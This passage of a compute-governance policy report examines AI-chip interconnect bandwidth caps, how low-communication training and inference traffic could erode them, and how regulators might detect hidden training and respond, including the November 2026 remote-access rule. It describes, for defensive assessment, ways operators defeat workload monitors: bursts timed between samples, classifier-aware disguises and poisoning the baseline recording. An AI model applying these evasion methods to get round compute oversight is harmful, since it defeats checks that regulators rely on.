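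Faster inference has the opposite effect. In early tests on engineering samples, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack. If the Vera Rubin rack draws at least as much power as the GB200 rack, it should produce at least 5.4 times the text traffic. But faster chips also shorten training steps unless each pod receives more text, so the ratio falls only to the extent that inference speeds up more than training.

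## Evidence that would show a shift

A cap based on one year's ratio of training to inference traffic can be wrong the next year, so a regulator needs to notice when training begins to require less bandwidth or inference begins to require more. Some of the evidence is public, such as training reports and chip specifications, but the rest has to come from measurements inside data centers.

### Public indicators

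| Indicator | Latest public value | When a new value appears |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs, compared with the largest low-communication run | About 1,000 times as much (December 2025) | After each large public run |
| Traffic saved in the largest low-communication run | 2,200-fold for data sent, 115-fold for data received (March 2026) | After each large public run |
| Leading models trained across several clusters | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 (both 2025) | Irregularly, when developers disclose it |
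| Link bandwidth of new inference chips | 2.5 TB/s, both directions (NVIDIA's LPU); 2.4 TB/s, direction not given (Google's TPU 8i) | With each chip generation |
| Spending on networks for inference clusters | Apparently none that separates inference from training | Yearly, if operators had to report it |

Epoch AI found the thousandfold gap by comparing low-communication runs, which used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, with models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in low-communication runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, and the compute used in the largest runs overall about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap, because it used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, fewer than the largest low-communication run Epoch AI had already counted.

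The size of the gap depends heavily on what is compared. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or less than about 210 times as many as Covenant-72B. In speed, Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than a leading data center. But Covenant-72B averaged about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second over its three months of training, which is about 5,000 times slower.

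A more serious problem is that the gap mostly reflects how many chips volunteers can gather. A large company could use the same methods on 100,000 chips in its next run, and the gap would disappear without the trend having predicted it. The saving in traffic is a more useful measure because it directly affects the traffic ratio, but any loss of quality has to be considered alongside it.

Training across several sites is also weak evidence of a shift, because sites with fast fiber links can train together without low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a reason to expect more multi-site training. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, so developers will have to build larger clusters or combine several. To interpret a multi-site run, a regulator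 would need to know how many training steps pass between exchanges and how much bandwidth each site has, which developers rarely disclose. For Google's first Gemini model, even the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

Most link specifications describe links inside the pod, where a cap does not apply, so the bandwidth leaving the pod is more informative. If chip makers raised that bandwidth faster than the bandwidth inside the pod in systems they sell for inference, that would suggest their customers expect to send KV caches or activations between pods.

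Spending is the weakest of these indicators. The same switches and cables can carry both kinds of traffic, and total spending rises whenever companies buy more chips. Even if operators reported spending per inference chip, an increase could come from higher prices instead of higher bandwidth.

### What traffic records show

Network switches can record the time, size and duration of each transfer and which machines it connects, without reading the data. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used such records to find faults in training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers kept their settings private. The software first groups the chips that exchange data, since chips working on separate jobs don't need to. It then uses transfer sizes to distinguish pipeline transfers, which are equal in size and spread throughout a step, from gradient transfers, which vary in size and mark the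 end of a step.

Software identified 19 training jobs from one minute of records from 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly classified every connection between chips as pipeline or data parallelism. Its reconstruction of the training steps was within 0.3 percent of the chips' own logs.

A regulator could use flow records in the same way to measure step time and gradient traffic, two of the figures that determine the traffic ratio. But Jiang and colleagues worked on a training platform, so they did not have to distinguish training from inference, and its customers were not trying to hide anything. The switches also cannot record traffic that stays inside a machine.

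Traffic patterns might help identify training. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes training traffic as bursty and highly predictable, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is random in its details. But low-communication training can lack this pattern, so not seeing it is poor evidence that no training is happening.

The total volume of data a pod sends is harder to disguise. A pod that sends 1.44 MB/s, the estimate for text inference with a 671-billion-weight model, sends about 3.7 TB in 30 days. That is less than three uncompressed gradients, or about 200 updates with the compression used for Covenant-72B. At 30 training steps per update, 200 updates would cover 6,000 steps, compared with about 235,000 in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Volume therefore limits how often a pod can have exchanged updates, but the limit depends on how well the developer can compress them and how long pods can train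 between exchanges.

Data volume over a long period is also a more reliable measure than momentary transfer speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an operator could time bursts to fall between their monitor's 15-second samples, in which case only the hourly total would trigger an alert.

Neither measure shows what kind of data is being sent. A transfer of about 1 GB could be the KV cache for a single 2,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a rank-16 LoRA update to the same model, or 500 million tokens of text. Its direction and timing may narrow the possibilities. Training that stays inside one pod does not appear in the traffic between pods.

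### Power and chip telemetry

To find training inside a pod, an inspector has to observe the chips. Low-communication training changes the traffic between groups but not the kind of work each chip does, so chip measurements should remain useful even if training traffic falls to the level of inference. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that as training and inference converge, they may become harder to tell apart, even with these measurements.

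Early classifiers were tested on users who had no reason to conceal what they were running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites one that was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing ten model architectures on a research cluster. More recent studies test methods for detecting whether a chip is training at all, including when its operator tries to conceal it.

The broadest of these is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). They took readings every second from nine of the counters built into NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their data covers 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models and in servers with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at detecting whether a chip was training.

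Over five rounds, researchers disguised AI training in new ways and retrained a classifier built to detect it on the disguises. The 20 types of disguise included adding idle time, slowing the chip and mixing training with inference. To imitate an operator using a new disguise, they tested the classifier on each type after training it only on the others. Average accuracy was 95.2 percent for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of training on several GPUs.

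In the last round, the operator knew how the classifier worked. One disguise ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the copy's estimated probability of training rose above 30 percent. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on disguises of this kind that were new to it, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

False alarms are another difficulty, because the classifier mistook 3.1 percent of other work for training. If that rate applied to every 30-second sample, a chip that only ran inference would cause almost 90 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to wait for several alarms in a row or accept a less sensitive setting. The method also needs tamper-proof counters, because the chip's owner controls the software that reads them and could report false values.

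A sensor clamped around the chip's power cable does not depend on the owner's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of an H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign that the chip was training a model was the brief dip in power caused by the weight update.

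The tests also included four disguises, which reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier still detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth, which hid short LoRA updates among a lot of inference, 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule specifically for the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

These classifiers learn from examples of training, so a new disguise can defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. This method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart had expected classification from power use to be difficult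 against a state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the system can learn to classify training as normal. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold. The system then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

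*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether one power meter could monitor a whole data center, since fitting a sensor to every chip in a large one would be a major project. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange gradients at the same time, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, escaped detection in 73 percent of the recordings. But over a full day, the method detected 87 percent of these disguised runs, and the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed for training.

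Low-communication training would probably weaken this signal. Groups that exchange updates only every hundred steps don't have to start each step together, so their rises and falls would partly cancel out at the meter. They would also spend less time waiting for data, and that waiting causes the dips. The simulations tested eight disguises but did not include low-communication training. The meter also detects any regular rhythm, including those of some programs unrelated to AI.

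Total energy use reveals less, because the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values of the numbers. An operator can save energy on the declared work and use it for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements of A100s that a power meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) Under the strictest additional conditions considered, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

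Combining chip sensors with flow records would give the most direct evidence of a shift. They would show one if the sensors indicated training in several pods and the flow records showed those pods regularly exchanging data but sending no more than a busy inference pod, which means a traffic ratio of about one or lower. Chip sensors alone would not be enough, since a pod training a small model by itself would also send very little.

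### Trigger values

The trigger values in this table are proposals original to this report, and no study or regulator has tested them. They are based on an example 671-billion-weight model with ten-second steps, and assume that only text leaves an inference pod and that the cap is 50 percent above what inference needs. The status column refers to large public runs.

| Traffic ratio | Reduction in training traffic that leads to it | Slowdown a cap could still cause | Status at the end of 2026 |
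|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 62-fold | 1,000-fold | Passed |
| 150 | 620-fold | 100-fold | Passed for data sent, not for data received |
| 15 | 6,200-fold | 10-fold | Not reached |
| 1 | 93,000-fold | None | Not reached |

A fall in the ratio to 1,500 is an early warning, because the cap can still slow training a hundredfold until the ratio drops below 150. At 15, a developer could make up for much of the slowdown by training for longer or with more chips.

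The second trigger is closer to being met than the table suggests. Sending updates at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 and exchanging them every 155 steps would reduce traffic 620-fold in both directions. Google's researchers have tested 4-bit updates and much longer intervals, although on far smaller models. A developer could therefore cross this threshold with existing techniques, but would first need to confirm that a large model trained this way is good enough.

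The required reduction also depends on the step time. With the 20-second steps implied by DeepSeek's figures, a 310-fold reduction would reach a ratio of 150. Streaming DiLoCo has already achieved a larger reduction in tests with one billion weights. A regulator would have to recalculate the triggers for current models and pods at least once per chip generation.

The cap would no longer work as intended if typical pods serving the leading text models regularly sent or received more than about 8 MB/s, apart from loading weights. This separate trigger for inference is between five and six times the estimate for text. Training in this example needs about 1.2 GB/s after a 115-fold reduction, so at 8 MB/s per pod the ratio of training to inference needs falls to 150. A few pods that process images should not set off the trigger, but a general move to separate prefill and decode pods would exceed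 it by a wide margin.

### Observations that would count against a shift

The strongest evidence that a cap still works would be large losses of quality in training runs split across many groups of GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5, and that a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a centralized one. By the same rule, a run on 32,000 GPUs would need about 3.3 times as much if every 72-GPU rack were capped, since it would have to be split into 440 groups. If tests with hundreds of groups confirmed losses of this size, evading a cap would still take much more computation, even when all the updates fit within the bandwidth limit. Much smaller losses would suggest that the cap no longer works.

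A second sign would be the training state of leading models outgrowing the memory of a pod. Each copy of a model would then have to be split across pods, and low-communication methods do not reduce the traffic within a copy. Memory per pod is public, but the size of the leading models usually is not.

For inference, a regulator could check whether traffic between pods grows only in proportion to the number of tokens the pods process. Proportional growth would suggest that operators keep the KV cache and the experts inside the pod. The evidence would be stronger if this pattern held as prompts grew longer, since longer prompts make the cache larger.

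If large companies continued to exchange full gradients between their sites, that would be much weaker evidence of what they could do under a cap, because they have fast fiber links and little reason to use less bandwidth.

### Unpublished methods

Almost all of this evidence comes from developers who chose to publish. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a fully open run, with public code, experiments and training logs. The model has 535 billion weights, uses 23 billion of them for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B took. Open Athena calls it the largest open training run that anyone can follow live, but the biggest private runs use more than 100 times as much computation.

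For those private runs, outsiders usually do not know the step time, the number of groups or the amount of data the groups exchange. Google DeepMind has published tests of DiLoCo on models with up to 12 billion weights, but these do not show whether any leading model was trained with the method.

Inference traffic is just as hard to observe from outside. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say whether production systems include cases that break the assumption behind bandwidth limits is a "big unknown". Traffic could be larger than in their tests, for example in inference at leading companies. The 8 MB/s trigger would therefore need a baseline from real services, which only their operators can provide.

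The best compression in public training runs may be ahead of what large companies use, because volunteers with ordinary internet connections have a stronger reason to compress their updates than a company with its own fiber. Companies are more likely to be ahead in scale and in knowing how the methods affect very large models.

An agreement to limit training would make public evidence less reliable. Scher and Thiergart expect violations to be covert and perhaps to use highly distributed training, and a developer planning a violation would have no reason to publish its methods. The largest saving in a public run is therefore a minimum estimate of what a determined developer could achieve. Once a cap is in force, a lack of new publications would not mean that progress had stopped.

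## How regulators could respond

Once training and inference need similar bandwidth across a boundary, any cap there that slows one also slows the other. A regulator who wants to slow only one then has to limit something else or check directly what the chips are running.

| Response | What it needs | Main cost to legitimate users | Does it work after an inversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on memory bandwidth | Chip specifications | Slower text generation | Yes, but it restricts inference more than training |
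| Limit on total computing power | Records of who uses which chips | Limits large inference services too | Yes |
| Limit on pod memory | Inspection of pods | Less room for KV caches | Partly, for models too large to train in one pod |
| Prefill and decode in one pod | A bandwidth cap | Less efficient use of chips | Only if the KV cache caused the inversion |
| Recomputing samples of work | Records and trusted computers | Some disclosure and extra computation | Yes |
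| Chip registry and location checks | Chip identities and regular reports | Paperwork | Yes, but they don't show what the chips do |
| Limits that regulators can update | New hardware and secure keys | Less control over their own chips | Only if the hardware can limit more than bandwidth |

### Changing what is measured

During decode, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H200 reads 4,800 GB/s, so it can generate at most 69 tokens per second for a single user (4,800 ÷ 70), unless a smaller model drafts tokens ahead. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit of 6,500 GB/s for case-by-case review. A chip at that limit could reach 93 tokens per second.

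A limit on memory bandwidth would still work if inference came to need more communication between chips than training, because it doesn't depend on how much communication each requires. But training and prefill depend more on arithmetic than decode does, so the limit would mainly restrict inference. It suits a government that wants to restrict both uses, but is a poor choice for one that wants to slow training while allowing inference. Operators can also divide a model among more chips to get more total memory bandwidth, so the limit would raise their costs more than it would stop them.

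Total computing power is a better measure of training than interconnect bandwidth. Every run requires computation however the chips communicate, and low-communication methods require more of it. By Epoch AI's rule, a run split among 440 groups of chips needs about 3.3 times as many operations. A limit on computing power therefore becomes stricter for developers who adopt these methods, while a bandwidth cap becomes looser. Better algorithms weaken both limits because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability.

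A per-chip threshold, such as the 2023 TPP threshold, does not limit how many weaker chips a company buys. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have addressed this by adding up the TPP each country received. According to BIS, chips approved under ordinary licenses would have counted against the host country's allocation, while companies with a special national authorization would have had their own allocations. The government never enforced the rule. It now applies a total to data center users instead.

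### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could rent one in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. Businesses grew up around these rentals. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to build data centers in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

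The new rule, in force since November 19, covers data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to such a data center. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which equals about 760 H100s or about 330 of the newer GB200 chips. That many GB200s would fill between four and five racks.

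Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out several features that make the rule broad:

- It applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, and to chips inside foreign-made equipment.
- It covers later changes of use. If an operator bought chips for permitted customers and then wants to transfer them to a service above the threshold, it needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.
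- Data centers that already provide this much computing power to the listed companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the shipments appear in monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

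*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to hinder companies in the listed countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) But chips count toward the threshold whether they are used for training or inference, so BIS did not have to define the difference, and no change in the traffic that either produces can make the threshold obsolete.

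The threshold is low compared with what leading developers use, but high enough for serious work. A data center just under the threshold could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about five months. At the same speed, training a model that requires 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 years.

### Linked data centers and low-communication training

The 12,000,000 TPP may be at a single data center or spread across "linked data centers". Without the provision for linked data centers, low-communication training would have made it easy to exceed the threshold in total while keeping each site below it. Three sites with 750 H100s each would all stay below the threshold, but together they would have more chips than DeepSeek used. They could train one model by exchanging compressed updates every hundred steps or so, and with only three sites the loss of quality would probably be small.

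Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This description sets no minimum link speed, so sites that exchange little data can count as linked. Regulators need to be able to cover such sites after an inversion.

It is less clear whether the definition covers DiLoCo. The groups in a DiLoCo run keep copies of the same weights, but they don't balance workloads the way a cloud service does. An inference service that sends each request to its least busy site fits the wording better, although its sites need to communicate much less. BIS could remove the doubt in the final rule by treating sites as linked whenever they contribute updates to the same model. This definition would also separate training from inference better than a bandwidth limit does, because copies that only serve users never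 combine updates.

Even with a clear definition, a supplier may not know that its customer's data center is training a model together with another company's. The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which depends on what customers disclose. The rule also exempts very small groups. The 20 participants in a Covenant-72B training round needed at least eight B200s each, or about 5.8 million TPP in total, less than half the threshold. That run was far smaller than a leading company's, so the exemption matters little today.

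### Reactions to the rule

Much of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action for months.

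For companies, the main problems are uncertainty and cost. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up sites are key subjects for public comments, which BIS accepts until January 19, 2027. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier data center deals were legal are open to dispute.

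The commercial effects began before any license deadline. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) relay reports that NVIDIA told manufacturers to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may return once operators have licenses.

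Companies may also change where they train and run models. SemiAnalysis predicts that Chinese developers will train at home and run inference abroad, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. The rule's effect on training will therefore depend on how many advanced chips are available inside China and whether the US government extends similar limits to US data centers.

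SemiAnalysis favors some restrictions, but Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that badly designed ones damage American interests.

### Redesigning the cap

A regulator could keep the bandwidth cap and change the other limits on a pod. The most useful change is to limit its memory, because training in DeepSeek's number formats takes 13 bytes per weight, while inference takes only one byte per weight plus the KV cache.

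Suppose an agreement limited each pod to 4 TB of memory, including CPU memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights would take up 0.67 TB, leaving 3.3 TB for caches. Training the same model takes 8.7 TB, so a developer would have to spread each copy over at least three pods and send activations across the capped links at every step. The largest model a developer could train in full inside one pod would have about 300 billion weights.

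Limiting each pod to 4 TB of memory would make inference more expensive by reducing the space for caches. With all its memory, a GB200 rack can hold about 187 million tokens of DeepSeek-V3's cache. With 4 TB, it could hold about 47 million, enough for 470 sessions of 100,000 tokens each. Because chips come with their memory attached, the limit would be easiest to inspect if pods had about 20 chips instead of 72, but smaller pods would also slow services that need fast answers. LoRA fine-tuning would still fit within the limit.

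Lucid Computing's design already limits memory to what the permitted models need, but keeping that limit current is difficult. If operators move to models ten times as large, the regulator has to raise the limit, and every pod can then train a larger model too.

A second change would keep prefill and decode in the same pod, so that the KV cache never leaves it. Regulators would not need to inspect for this separately, because a strict bandwidth cap already enforces it. At 8 MB/s, the 7 GB cache of a 100,000-token session would take about 15 minutes to leave the pod, so operators would stop sending it.

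Keeping the cache inside the pod restores the much higher traffic ratios for text, which reverses an inversion caused by inference but not one caused by training. The cap would still slow a training run with infrequent, heavily compressed updates only about sixfold. Operators would also lose the freedom to run each phase of inference on the hardware that suits it best.

### Recomputing samples of declared work

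Inspectors can also check what the chips computed. The operator declares its work and keeps records of the inputs, the software and the results. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of the recorded calculations on trusted computers and compare their results with the operator's. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a version for training, in which the developer saves the weights at intervals and inspectors repeat the steps between two saved versions.

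Random selection keeps the work manageable. If 1 percent of the declared results are false, the chance that 300 samples include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

One step of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 20 seconds on 2,048 chips, or 11 chip-hours. Repeating 300 steps would take about 3,400 chip-hours, roughly 0.13 percent of the run.

Checking a training run by repeating part of it should be easier for low-communication training than for ordinary training. A group's work between two exchanges depends only on the shared weights at the start and the text it trains on, so an inspector can repeat that work without involving the other groups. For Covenant-72B, this would take 20 minutes on at least eight B200s.

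The method needs records that the operator cannot rewrite. Equipment at the pod boundary could provide them by storing fingerprints of the data that crosses it, as in Amodo Design's tests. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips that add numbers in a different order round them differently.

Companies would be reluctant to hand over their weights and their users' conversations, so the trusted computers could be located in the operator's building and report only whether the results match. Both sides would first have to agree on the hardware and software.

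Recomputation does not depend on traffic volumes, so it works after an inversion. However, it confirms only the work the operator declared. To learn whether the chips did anything else, inspectors have to compare the declared work with the chips' available time or monitor the chips with sensors. Most of the burden on legitimate users therefore comes from record-keeping and access, and only a little from computation.

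### Chip registries and location checks

Every other control depends on the regulator knowing where the chips are. A registry would record each chip's identity, owner and site, and require a report of any change. It would cost little compared with the price of the chips.

Regulators collect some of this information under current rules. Baker McKenzie advises exporters applying under the January 2026 rule to compile lists of remote users in the countries concerned and to tighten customer checks. The November rule adds monthly reports on certain shipments. Neither rule creates a continuous record of a chip's location after sale.

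The gap appears to be large. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips totaling more than 1.5 GW have reached China. At 1.4 to 2 kW per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Part of the evidence is indirect. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China counts goods by where they were made, so the difference includes servers that arrived through other countries. Many of these servers contain no AI chips, but they infer from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 that AI servers make up much of the trade. A registry would replace such inferences with a count of the chips that owners report.

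Regulators can test the reports with location checks. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 2 ms proves that the chip is at most 300 km from the server. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the check needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centers.

A chip's correct location does not show who uses it or for what. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verifying the end use of chips inside China as structurally very difficult, because buyers can redirect them after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. A registry would help most with the November rule, since BIS could add up the TPP at sites that serve the same customers. An inversion would not affect it.

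### Hardware with limits that can change after sale

The H800's slower links are permanent, even though the American rule they were designed to meet lasted only a year. Hardware with adjustable limits would avoid this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which adds a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. The processor would observe what the chip does and block or slow work that breaks the rules. An authority could change the rules later by sending a digitally signed update.

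A simpler device might only throttle, slowing a link or chip once it reaches a limit. Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment that works this way, and O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable limit on how many chips may connect. Simple devices are easier to build and inspect, but one that can only change a bandwidth limit is of little use after an inversion. Regulators would then need hardware that can also limit memory, count connected chips or keep records for recomputation.

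Regulators would also have to decide who controls the updates. If a single government holds the signing key, foreign buyers have to trust it not to slow or disable their chips in a dispute. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, although the company denied there were any. An agreement could require several governments to sign each update, which would reassure buyers but make updates slower. A security flaw in the update system could also put many data centers at risk at once.

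Most existing chips could not be fitted with a secure processor of this kind, so the method would take years to have full effect. The stock of chips is growing quickly, which would shorten that time. If the world's total AI computing power tripled in a year and every new chip had the mechanism, it would cover two thirds of the total by the end of that year.

### How fast rules can change

Governments have taken from days to years to act on AI chips. The table compares the legal instruments, and the example for the last one is an environmental treaty.

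| Instrument | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a company | License requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Days |
| Guidance on an existing rule | Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, May 2026 | About two and a half years after the requirement began |
| Revised threshold | Removal of the interconnect parameter, October 2023 | One year after the original rule |
| Interim final rule | Remote access, November 2026 | Three days from release to effect, 18 months after BIS promised a new regime |
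| Legislation | Remote access bill | Passed by the House but not yet law in mid-November 2026 |
| Treaty amendment | Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | 26 months from adoption to entry into force |

An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented, and Johnson notes that agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies. Using one is why the last step in November took only three days. The preceding 18 months went into deciding what the rule should contain and which department would prevail, so faster legal procedures would have saved very little of that time. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* still described the new rule as unfinished days before its release.

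Guidance can be slow for similar reasons. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that its license requirement covers companies outside China with Chinese parent companies. The requirement had existed since November 2023, but BIS clarified it only after questions arose about whether Chinese companies were obtaining advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia.

Companies adapt to a new rule faster than governments fix its weaknesses. BIS released its first thresholds on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and NVIDIA announced the A800 the following month. BIS took another 11 months to close the gap in its rule. Bandwidth needs change only slightly more gradually. The estimated bandwidth need of a busy text-only inference pod rose about 17-fold between 2024 and 2026, and the largest published saving in outgoing training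 traffic grew more than fivefold between early 2025 and March 2026.

Regulators need to review a bandwidth cap about once a year. They can update it that often through letters and interim rules if officials have already agreed on what to do, but not through a treaty that requires every country to ratify each new limit.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a way around this problem. Countries have to ratify amendments to it, such as the Kigali Amendment, but they can vote to tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers. These adjustments bind all parties, normally after six months. An AI treaty could similarly fix the purpose of a cap and the method of calculating it, and leave the number to a technical body.

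### Scheduled reviews and automatic triggers

A review clause requires the regulator to reconsider a limit on a fixed schedule, such as every year or with each chip generation. For a bandwidth cap, the review would recalculate the traffic ratio from current models, pods and training methods. The main advantage of a review clause is that the regulator can start the review without anyone first proving that something has gone wrong.

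A review can still end without a decision. A sunset clause prevents this by letting the limit expire unless the regulator renews it, but it gives opponents a reason to delay. For a limit that protects against dangerous training runs, staying in force until the parties agree on a new one would be safer than expiring.

Automatic triggers can take effect between reviews. For instance, if the traffic ratio fell to 150, the agreement could require pod memory limits and more recomputation to start within 90 days, without further negotiation. The parties would agree on the response before they knew which of them it would burden most.

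How regulators respond matters more than the exact trigger value. The simplest formula would keep the cap at 1.5 times the traffic of typical inference pods, so the cap would rise whenever inference traffic rose, including when operators moved prefill and decode into separate pods to save money. The cap would still leave enough bandwidth for inference but would lose its effect on training. Regulators should instead respond to a rise in inference traffic by reviewing whether the extra traffic is necessary, and to a fall in training traffic by adopting controls that don't depend on bandwidth.

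Triggers also need reliable measurements. Developers know best how much their training traffic has fallen, but they have little reason to report a drop that would lead to stricter inspection. A trigger based on public training runs is harder to manipulate but may take effect late.

### The case against frequent revision

Companies plan data centers years ahead and borrow against their future income. Each new rule can bar them from selling chips they already have or serving existing customers, as the reaction to the November rule suggests. NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 resulted from a single letter. If investors expect the limits to change every few months, they will demand higher returns for the risk, including from companies that only run inference.

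Revisions can also weaken a control, because each one gives companies and foreign governments another chance to bargain. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Forty-one days later, it suspended the rule for a year (BIS 2025). In January 2026, BIS loosened its policy on the H200 by replacing the presumption of denial. A government that expects pressure to loosen its rules might prefer a crude limit that stays in place.

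Frequent changes to a bandwidth cap are a particular burden on inspectors, who have to test new settings, retrain staff and persuade other countries that the change is not an attempt to gain an advantage. A limit on total computing power needs less of this work, because new communication methods don't require regulators to revise it.

These costs come mostly from unpredictable changes. A yearly review on a known date, with a published formula and six months' notice, would let operators plan for the result. Regulators would still need to make emergency changes if a developer demonstrated a method that defeated the cap outright. Most other revisions could wait for the review if the original cap left enough margin for a year of progress. That would be difficult on current trends, since inference traffic alone has been growing much faster than a 50 percent margin would allow for in a year.
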